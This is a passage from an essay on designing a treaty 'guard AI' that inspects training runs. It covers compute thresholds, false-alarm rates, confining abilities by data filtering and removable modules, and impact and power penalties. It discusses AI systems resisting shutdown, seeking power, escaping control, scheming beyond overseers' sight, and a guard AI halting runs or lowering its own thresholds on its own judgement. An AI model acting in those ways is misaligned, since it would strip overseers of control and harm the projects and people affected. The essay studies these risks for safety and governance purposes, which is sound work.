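| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |

At g = 3, the run would still be just large enough for the treaty to ban it, and it would take so long that it would be hard to hide. At g = 16, someone could finish the run in a month on unmonitored chips. At g = 60, the run would not need the inspectors' approval.

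Published estimates of g cover this whole range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 for models of a fixed size with a fixed amount of data. Ho and colleagues estimated 2.83 in 2024, as cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of about 3 or 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a looser estimate, that the computing needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more.

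Comparing individual models directly gives higher but less reliable figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got results from 2 to 400 this way, with a median of about 10, and describes the method as quite unreliable. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the least training compute needed to reach each level of ability has fallen, then averages the rates across levels using weights the author chose by judgement.

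There may be no single value of g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a new network design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The benefit of both depends on the size of the run. If that is right, small hidden runs may gain less from new methods than the table suggests. I would still plan for a g well above 3, because several of the estimates are higher and a guard AI designed for slow progress will miss the runs it is meant to find.

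If a guard AI acts on its own judgement with a fixed threshold, it will gradually stop detecting dangerous runs while appearing to work perfectly. If it can lower the threshold itself, then at g = 16 it would have to lower it 256-fold in two years, which could bring universities and small companies under its power without anyone having agreed to that. People should set the threshold, and the guard AI should only tell them when the threshold looks out of date.

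Updates to the thresholds would have to be quick, because at g = 16 the computing needed for a given ability halves every three months. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions once a year from 2027, and the legislature then has to act on them. The EU's Commission must amend its threshold when necessary, and the Act's explanatory text says that tests of ability should supplement the threshold. Under the draft treaty's faster procedure, the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it.

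No procedure can keep the threshold useful forever. Barnett notes that if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous AI, governments could no longer control such AIs by controlling computing. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research that would make training more efficient. If such a chip could train a dangerous AI, that would be a case of what Armstrong calls model splintering, because the amount of computing used in training would no longer indicate how dangerous an AI is.

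### Testing what an AI can do

An AI's danger is more closely related to its abilities than to the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act already allows for this, since a model can count as a systemic risk because of its tested capabilities, regardless of how much computation was used. The Commission can also classify a model by its own decision, after considering criteria such as the model's size, its data and the kinds of input it handles. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these criteria.

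AI companies have their own capability thresholds. California requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they define and assess the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In September 2026, OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. But if a guard AI adopted each company's levels, it might class the same model as dangerous at one company and acceptable at another. A company could also write a more lenient test to avoid inspection.

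The tests may understate what an AI can do. MIRI's staff warn that the tests often don't match real use, and that testers may not find the instructions or tools that bring out an ability.

The more serious objection is that a model has to exist before it can be tested, as Astra did before OpenAI classed it as Critical. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many machines, and the leading free models are only about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once a test found a catastrophically dangerous model, the guard AI would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it, which is a much larger job than watching training runs.

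The model might also resist being shut down. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* considers safety plans that test an AI for dangerous general ability and shut it down if it has too much. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid this, and by the time people see the risk, it may be able to stop them from switching it off.

Conitzer suggests giving the AI the main goal of being switched off, and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't manage that. Developers would put it in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch just outside. They could add puzzles that require a worrying ability, such as understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and solving any of them would open the enclosure. A dangerously capable AI would then switch itself off, so developers wouldn't have to detect the ability first. But they might choose the wrong puzzles, or restart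 the AI behind a stronger enclosure because they want its work. The suggestion also doesn't help if a developer refuses to use it.

Testing during training would give an earlier warning. Under the draft treaty, inspectors can examine saved versions of a model partway through a monitored training run and order a pause if they find something worrying. Such testing would work best for abilities that develop gradually.

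Forecasting what a model will be able to do is harder. Companies train small models and use the results to predict how well a larger one will guess the next piece of text. MIRI's staff point out that this score has no clear meaning outside training, so someone has to work out what it implies about real abilities. The forecasts also assume that methods and data stay the same, but a secret project might be dangerous because it changes them.

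### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from AIs that combine strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify. An AI has strong generality if it works on many kinds of task, including ones it was not deliberately trained for, and can learn new ones, as GPT-4 could. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of his examples.

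His proposed rules get stricter as an AI has more of these properties. If an AI has one, a developer can train it freely. If it has two, the developer must register the training. If it has all three, a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer must also guarantee limits on the risk of major harm and include an off switch that nobody can remove.

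This would spare many useful AIs that a computing threshold catches. But it can be too lenient, because an AI with only one of the properties may still be dangerous. Keep the Future Human concedes in a note that an expert AI for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions. It can also be too strict. A general AI that does expert accounting unattended has all three properties, but most people would not want a guard AI to treat it as a threat to humanity.

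The definition is also hard to apply in advance. A general, expert model that only answers questions has two of the properties, but it may gain the third when somebody connects it to software that lets it act. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to" is meant to cover this, but people will disagree about what counts as easy. His rules apply before training, so inspectors would have to forecast all three properties, which raises the same difficulties as forecasting any other ability.

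### False alarms

Even with a good definition, a guard AI will make mistakes. Suppose it watches 10,000 training runs, 5 of which would produce a dangerous AI, and flags 99% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented and probably generous, because nobody can measure how well a detector recognises a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

On average, the guard AI would flag 4.95 of the 5 dangerous runs. It would also flag 1% of the 9,995 harmless runs, or about 100. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the roughly 105 flags would be right, because there are so many more harmless runs than dangerous ones.

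Lowering a computing threshold to keep up with better training methods produces more false alarms, because the guard AI has to watch more runs. If it had to watch 100,000 runs to find the same 5, it would wrongly flag about 1,000, and only about 1 flag in 200 would be right.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates, rechecking the 105 flagged runs would leave about 5 dangerous runs and 1 harmless one still flagged. But two tests that rely on the same idea of danger would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as a visit to the site or an interview with the staff.

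The guard AI can also miss a dangerous run. If it detects 99% of dangerous runs, the chance of missing at least one out of 5 is about 5%. With 5 such runs every year, the chance would reach about 40% after ten years, provided that the misses were independent. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once, so a 99% detection rate would not be good enough for them. Flagging runs on weaker evidence would catch more of the dangerous ones but also produce more false alarms.

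If the guard AI could halt runs on its own judgement, it would stop about 100 harmless projects to catch 5 dangerous ones. That could be acceptable if each halt lasted a few days and any of the 5 might have killed everyone, but it would be terrible if halting a run meant sabotaging a computing centre in another country. The guard AI's confidence in a flag should therefore limit the response to it. A flag that is right 1 time in 20 justifies a closer look or a short pause, but not destroying anything.

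Officials could investigate 105 reports, so the guard AI is useful even if it only makes reports. But if the first 50 turn out to be wrong, officials may stop taking the reports seriously and dismiss a correct one. Each report should therefore include an estimate of how often similar reports have been right.

The participating governments set a computing threshold for the guard AI and review it at least every three months. If a training run exceeds the threshold, the guard AI tests saved versions of the model for abilities on a list that the governments also write, starting with the ability to automate AI research and the ability to evade human control. It reports the run if it finds one of these abilities or expects the finished model to have one, and the officials decide whether the likely harm justifies a halt. The guard AI may say that the threshold or the list is out of date, but it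 may not change either. It will therefore sometimes have to leave alone a run that it considers dangerous but that is below the threshold.

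## Limiting the AI to a domain

The guard AI is allowed to inspect only the computing centres that governments have opened to it, but it could break that rule if it had the ability and a reason. A domain limit can also restrict its abilities. Ideally, it would know enough to judge a training run but too little to do serious harm elsewhere. The Bounded AI proposal from Convergence Analysis describes how to write such a limit.

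### Useful but not catastrophic

Mateusz pictures each AI as a point in a space with one dimension for every ability. Above a certain boundary, an AI's combined abilities let it have effects that nobody can limit or interrupt. He hopes there is a lower boundary above which an AI can already deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. Developers would aim for the region between these boundaries. An AI there would be very good at some things and poor at others, like AlphaFold, which is useful to biologists but won't cause a global catastrophe by itself.

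Nobody knows where these boundaries are, and Mateusz asks whether the region between them exists. If an AI might be close to the upper boundary, he also wants people to be able to notice harmful effects and stop them before they become unacceptable. He admits that this second protection could fail if an AI schemes in ways that people can't see.

To write the limit, developers state how large the AI's effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside its domain and outside it. One of Mateusz's examples is an AI that guides a surgical robot. A mistake inside its domain could kill the patient, so the AI first tries its plan on a digital model of the patient's body, and it defers to a human surgeon when the outcome is very uncertain and the possible harm is great. Its effects outside the domain need tighter limits, because developers usually have less control there. The system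 counts as a Bounded AI if what developers have stated is enough to conclude that using it won't cause unacceptable damage.

Developers can answer the questions only if they understand the domain. Mateusz therefore rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though he would allow parts of it that people can reliably check. This matters for the guard AI because its work overlaps with safety research. People can check whether it ran a list of tests correctly, but its opinion of a new training method is much harder to check.

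Developers also write a list of abilities the AI must have and a list of abilities it must lack. For an AI that writes software, Mateusz requires skill in software engineering and forbids the ability to copy itself elsewhere, improve itself, or deliberately add backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. But a programmer who can find and close a backdoor can usually write one. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that cause unacceptable damage, and he thinks such domains are common. In a high-risk domain, the list of forbidden abilities can easily turn into a list of actions the AI is able to take but is supposed to avoid.

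### The model and the system around it

Both lists apply to the whole system, so developers can build two systems with different domains from one model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to The Hacker News (2026). If Fable 5's safeguards flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model. Mythos 5 makes the cybersecurity abilities available only to a vetted group that includes cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure.

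A limit on the system is quick to add and adjust, but it is also quick to remove, and a thief who stole the model would get all of its abilities. Mateusz points out that safeguards around a model work only if the model can't get past them. Some limits therefore have to apply to the model itself.

He also discusses a proposal that uses both sorts of limit, though he doesn't necessarily take it seriously. Developers would train a scientist AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian, a language nobody has spoken for thousands of years. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English, but only if they were about medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone, and people could look for it by searching the internet for unexpected Sumerian.

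### Limits on how an AI thinks

Arbital also discusses limiting the AI's reasoning. Its guiding principle is that an AI should not run a dangerous search at all, because that is safer than running the search and relying on a good result. A guard AI built this way would never work out how to escape from a computing centre, so safety would not depend on whether it chose to stay.

Arbital suggests several ways to limit an AI. Under what it calls behaviorism, the AI may not model other minds in more detail than its developers have approved. Under mild optimization, the AI stops searching once it finds a plan that is good enough. Taskishness extends this restraint to every part of the AI, so that each tries to do only a limited amount. Low impact would give the AI a preference against carrying out large plans, and it requires finding a formula for impact.

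All of these face the same obstacle. More resources and more intelligence help with almost any task, so developers would have to remove the AI's reasons to outgrow its limits everywhere those reasons came up.

### The guard AI's specification

The table below lists the answers to Mateusz's four questions for the guard AI. The AI's domain consists of the training runs that governments have opened to inspection and its own reports on those runs.

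| | How large the effects can be | How people can interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | It reads code and records, tests copies of saved models on a sealed machine, and sends reports. It can't change or halt a run. | Officials can end an inspection at any time, and no run stops until they order it. |
| Outside the domain | It has no network connection, no accounts and no computers of its own. It affects the outside world only through its reports. | Officials can withdraw a false report, but they can't undo what people have already done because of it. |

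The bottom right cell is the weakest, because switching off the guard AI won't undo an attack that a leaked report has provoked. Officials can reduce this risk by keeping reports secret until they have checked them.

The two lists are harder to write, because most of the abilities the guard AI needs are close to ones it should lack.

| Required abilities | Forbidden abilities |
|---|---|
| Understand training methods, including new ones | Design or improve AIs, including itself |
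| Find hidden code and altered records | Break into computers or copy itself to them |
| Predict what a model under test will do | Predict its overseers well enough to evade them |
| Recognise a model that manipulates people | Manipulate people |

Virology, weapons design, finance and politics can go on the forbidden list without much loss. The guard AI may have to test whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon, but it can do this without understanding the answers if experts write the questions and an answer key.

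An answer key doesn't help with the first row, because an AI that can recognise a dangerous new training method may understand enough to use it. The third row conflicts with Arbital's restriction on modelling minds, because predicting what another AI will do means modelling its mind. Developers could approve detailed models of the AIs under test and forbid detailed models of people, but an AI that learned from human writing may resemble people in many ways.

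Fable 5 may already show the conflict in the second row. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the magazine CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to the weaker model, according to a report reposted by longform.social. This is one person's early experience, but a guard AI would do the same kind of work every day.

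Anthropic set a narrower limit for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to SecurityWeek, users may ask the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. The model still blocks requests to test a system by breaking into it, or to write exploits, programs that carry out an attack. The guard AI needs a similar boundary between finding weaknesses and using them. Whether developers can build that boundary into the model itself depends on how far they can separate one ability from another.

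### Leaving a subject out of training

A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. The most direct way to keep it from learning about a subject is to remove that subject from the text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which could return harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

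The researchers used questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, to measure what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

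They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, and harmed other abilities less. For the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering the training data of powerful AIs.

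But filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied with a question. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer next to each question, the filtered models did well. Another method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented models from using the passage in this way. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

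This is an especially serious problem for the guard AI. Its developers could remove all AI research from its training data, but its job involves reading other people's training code, so it would pick up the forbidden knowledge from every project it inspected. Until then, it would do the inspections badly.

### Putting a subject in a removable part

Developers could instead let a model learn a dangerous subject but confine what it learns to one part of the network, which they can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example leads to small adjustments throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that examples about a chosen subject change only a chosen region. Deleting that region should then remove what the model learned about the subject.

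In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used an improved version to train a small model, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles adjusted only the reserved parts, and the researchers switched those parts off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

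After deleting the reserved parts, the researchers fine-tuned the model to see how quickly it could relearn biology. It took 350 steps to catch up with a model that had never lost the subject, the same number as after strict filtering. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject, took only 50 steps. Training with reserved parts took 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

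Routing also works better than filtering when some dangerous documents are unlabelled. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialise in Spanish, they absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories.

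Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the method worked nearly as well as training a separate model on filtered data.

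Roland and colleagues also measured how much of a subject general knowledge can replace. They compared a limited model with an ordinary one that learned everything, and recorded how far through training the ordinary model was when it predicted text equally well. When only half the documents were labelled, the match came 60% of the way through training for switched-off subjects and 85% for filtering. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from knowing ordinary language, because a model can guess many of the words in a virology paper without knowing any virology. The gap between limited and ordinary models widened as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate abilities that overlap substantially.

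All of these methods require developers to train a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved knowledge of a subject into a new part of an existing model. They used models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few experts for each token. They added eight experts to each layer and trained the router to send dangerous material to these new experts. They then removed the new experts and applied light unlearning to whatever dangerous knowledge remained.

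Qwen3.5, one of the three models tested, fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, not far above chance. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, more than half of the general loss was in biology and health subjects, although these make up only 15% of the questions. An AI that loses a dangerous subject therefore tends to lose some related subjects too, and the subjects related to dangerous AI research are the ones the guard AI most needs.

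### Whether the limits last

The guard AI will need regular retraining as other developers change their methods, so its limits have to last through retraining. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of general instructions that included no life sciences. Qwen3.5's score on the biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with the new method, and from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost its original score, with the strongest rival method. Another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the new method.

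In this comparison, the removable experts stayed in place during fine-tuning and were removed afterwards, so they could absorb anything related to biology. The results therefore apply to developers who retrain their own model before releasing it, and less to a thief who retrains a model without those experts. The guard AI's developers could also keep the experts in place during retraining, but they would have to retrain it many times. They should test it for forbidden knowledge after each round, because small gains could add up.

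Most of these experiments tested whether a model could answer questions or predict text about a subject, but some of the abilities developers might want to limit are skills. Copying itself to another computer, for example, takes general programming and planning, so developers couldn't prevent it by removing a particular set of documents. Persuasion is similar, since almost everything people write contains something about how people think.

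*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) gives two more reasons for doubt. In experiments on an artificial task, a network sometimes had to train on a wide range of material to learn one narrow skill, because the skill depended on simpler ones. The paper also reports that skills in large models often aren't confined to separate parts that developers can remove.

### How uneven abilities are in 2026

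Mateusz supported his proposal with evidence from early 2025 that broad knowledge did not make a model competent at everything. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that writes reports, failed to add four-digit numbers. Companies also had to do a lot of work to make a general model useful for a particular job. He thought this might change soon.

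AI capabilities had changed a good deal by 2026, at least in cybersecurity. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These attacks require a model to combine several skills, so they measure competence better than a quiz does.

Opus 5 is a more direct test of Mateusz's argument, because Anthropic deliberately gave it no special training in cyberattacks. In its safety report, Anthropic attributes the model's cybersecurity skill to general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of Anthropic's tests, nearly the same as Mythos 5's 80%. But it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

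In another test, models tried to write working exploits for the Firefox browser. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, gives Anthropic's figures for 250 attempts by each model. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are therefore still partly separate abilities, but the gap between them can shrink quickly. Opus 5 was about six times as successful as Opus 4.8, though neither had special training in cyberattacks.

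These results don't contradict the filtering experiments, because holding back special training is a much weaker measure than removing a subject from pretraining. In April 2026, Anthropic said that during training it had tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities in particular. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in that area, but it was also less capable overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attempt worked.

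AI abilities are still uneven, as Mateusz said. But a weakness that nobody designed can disappear in the next model, so the guard AI's developers shouldn't treat it as a limit.

### What the guard AI may know

The guard AI keeps its knowledge of AI research and computer security because it needs that knowledge to do its job. Its developers filter virology, weapons design and other unneeded subjects out of its pretraining data. They don't train it to write exploits or to persuade people, and they test every new version for both abilities. If a version exceeds a level that the governments have set, the developers don't use it.

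The other limits apply to the system around the model. The guard AI works on a sealed machine with too little computing power to train a capable AI. It writes its reports on a fixed form that has room for evidence but not for advice about politics, and human inspectors conduct any interviews with a project's staff. Someone who stole the guard AI could run it without these limits and use it to help build the systems it was meant to detect, so the governments have to protect it as carefully as they would a dangerous AI.

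## Limiting how much power or impact the AI has

The guard AI must keep some dangerous knowledge to do its job, so its developers would like a further limit that holds even when an AI is able to do great harm. One candidate is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, or the AI's own options, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Developers subtract the score from the AI's reward, which discourages large changes of every kind.

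Designers could list each harmful change the AI should be penalised for, but such a list is never complete. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein give a low-impact AI the goal of maximising

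U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous penalty by producing an enormous number of paperclips.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never switches on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through, and ¬X for the gas blocking it. The AI should act so that the future given X is much like the future given ¬X.

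Any action moves countless atoms, and the differences spread. To ignore the unimportant ones, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each possible world by a long list of readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same readings count as the same world. The penalty is then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

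Here V_w is the list of readings in a possible world w. P(V_w | X) is the AI's estimate of the probability of those readings if it switches on, and P(V_w | ¬X) is its estimate if it doesn't. The term max_w selects the world for which the two estimates differ most. If the only reading were whether the Shanghai exchange rises tomorrow, and the AI's presence raised the probability from 50% to 51%, R would be 0.01.

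Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of readings, so that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. But any exact combination of a billion readings is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off, so the largest gap in the formula could be tiny even if the AI had transformed the world. Adding up the gaps for all the combinations would avoid this problem, and the paper does allow for softer versions of the formula.

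The approach works well when an AI's actions have large effects by chance. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, serves apricots instead of biscuits, and so swings a very close election. The AI could not have foreseen this, so its estimates hardly differ and the penalty stays low. But the approach is unreliable if the AI already controls the world, because it could then set the readings to whatever values it wanted. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that the penalty will stop an AI before it gains that much control.

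They also suggest measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little effect on the present. An AI's penalty would depend on how much evidence an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps 50 years later, to work out whether the AI had ever run.

### Letting one wanted effect through

An AI that changes nothing is useless. Its developers could start with a very high μ, at which it does nothing, and lower μ until it begins to work. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. The developers might lower μ a million times without any result, and the next step might make the AI do something dangerous. There might be no safe setting, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

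One proposal is to limit the AI's impact but exempt the one effect that people want. Suppose the AI's only job is to send a message, O. If the AI fails to switch on, a random generator sends a message instead, which has a very small chance of being O. Developers compare the world in which the AI sent O with the world in which the generator happened to send it. They penalize the AI for any other influence it has, but not for the content of the message, which could therefore still be very dangerous.

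Developers can also exempt a particular result from the limit. In another of the paper's examples, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. People later announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. With the AI off, the chance of them announcing that it did is 1 in 1,000. The AI may make that announcement far more likely, but it must otherwise leave the world as it would have been after a lucky random choice.

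A third method uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if Alice and Bob can move around and meet, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the AIs' behaviour to become undefined in that case.

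### Counting what the AI can still reach

Nobody needs to choose a billion readings if the formula measures lost options instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes long journeys count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the quickest route takes three steps, reach(x, y) is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss:

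d = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

In this formula, c is the current state, b is the baseline state, S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in S. Σ_s sums over every state s in S. The term max(…, 0) counts losses of reachability in full and gains as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this in gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can quickly push the box down into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take slightly longer and push it to the right. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because both pushes made an exact return impossible and so got the maximum penalty. It would likewise penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because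 it put more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route.

The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, so a world with a thousand states has about a million pairs to calculate. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld and suggest using a smaller set of representative states.

### Choosing the baseline

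The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a sushi restaurant scenario, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent trained to keep the starting state reachable has an incentive to stop the customer from eating. With this baseline, agents trained on relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

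A world in which the agent never acted is a better baseline in the restaurant example, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But it causes a different problem when the agent must rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is whole. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

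The fix is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. In the tests, no agent with this baseline put the vase back or took the sushi.

However, a comparison at a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The formula therefore has to compare two simulations that run for many steps, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that step on.

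Doing nothing can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent stops steering. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A baseline of following the road would solve this, but somebody would have to define a new baseline for every task.

Undoing one's actions can also be good. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. They suggest comparing a whole plan with doing nothing for the same short period. The robot would then have a reason to close the door, but the comparison would miss any effect that appeared after the period ended.

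### A formula for power

Relative reachability ignores gains, so an AI that took over every computer in the world without losing any options would pay nothing for it. A limit on power needs a measure that goes up as well as down. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which became a chapter of Alexander Turner's thesis, defines one:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is a goal, written as a reward for being in each state. E is the average over goals drawn at random from a chosen collection. V_R(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

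Suppose an agent stands in a hall and will spend the rest of time in whichever room it enters. Each goal it might have gives every room a random value between 0 and 1. If the hall has one door, the agent gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. With three doors, it can choose the best room for its goal, so its power is 3/4. With nine doors, its power is 9/10. Switching the agent off is like locking all the doors but one, which reduces its power to 1/2.

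Turner proves that, in a range of reasonable situations, most goals give a perfect decision-maker reason to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. This definition of power averages how well an AI could achieve each of a set of goals. A developer who uses it has to choose the goals, and that choice affects how much power the AI counts as having. If every goal were about the same room, an AI with nine doors to choose from would have no more power than an AI with only the door to that room.

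### Attainable utility preservation

The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve it from its present position. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed penalising an agent for changing its attainable utility for a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals. Breaking equipment in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designers should have specified but didn't. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many different goals may therefore preserve its ability to achieve that one too.

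In a later version, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (L/N) × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the reward for the task, N is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a first and then does everything it can to achieve that goal. The vertical bars make every change positive, whether a gain or a loss, and Σ_i adds up the changes for all N goals. L is the weight of the penalty (λ in the papers).

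Suppose there are three auxiliary goals and doing nothing leaves the attainable utility of each at 10.

| | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Average change | Total with L = 0.5 | Total with L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action A | 1 | 9, 11, 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 3 | 5, 16, 14 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

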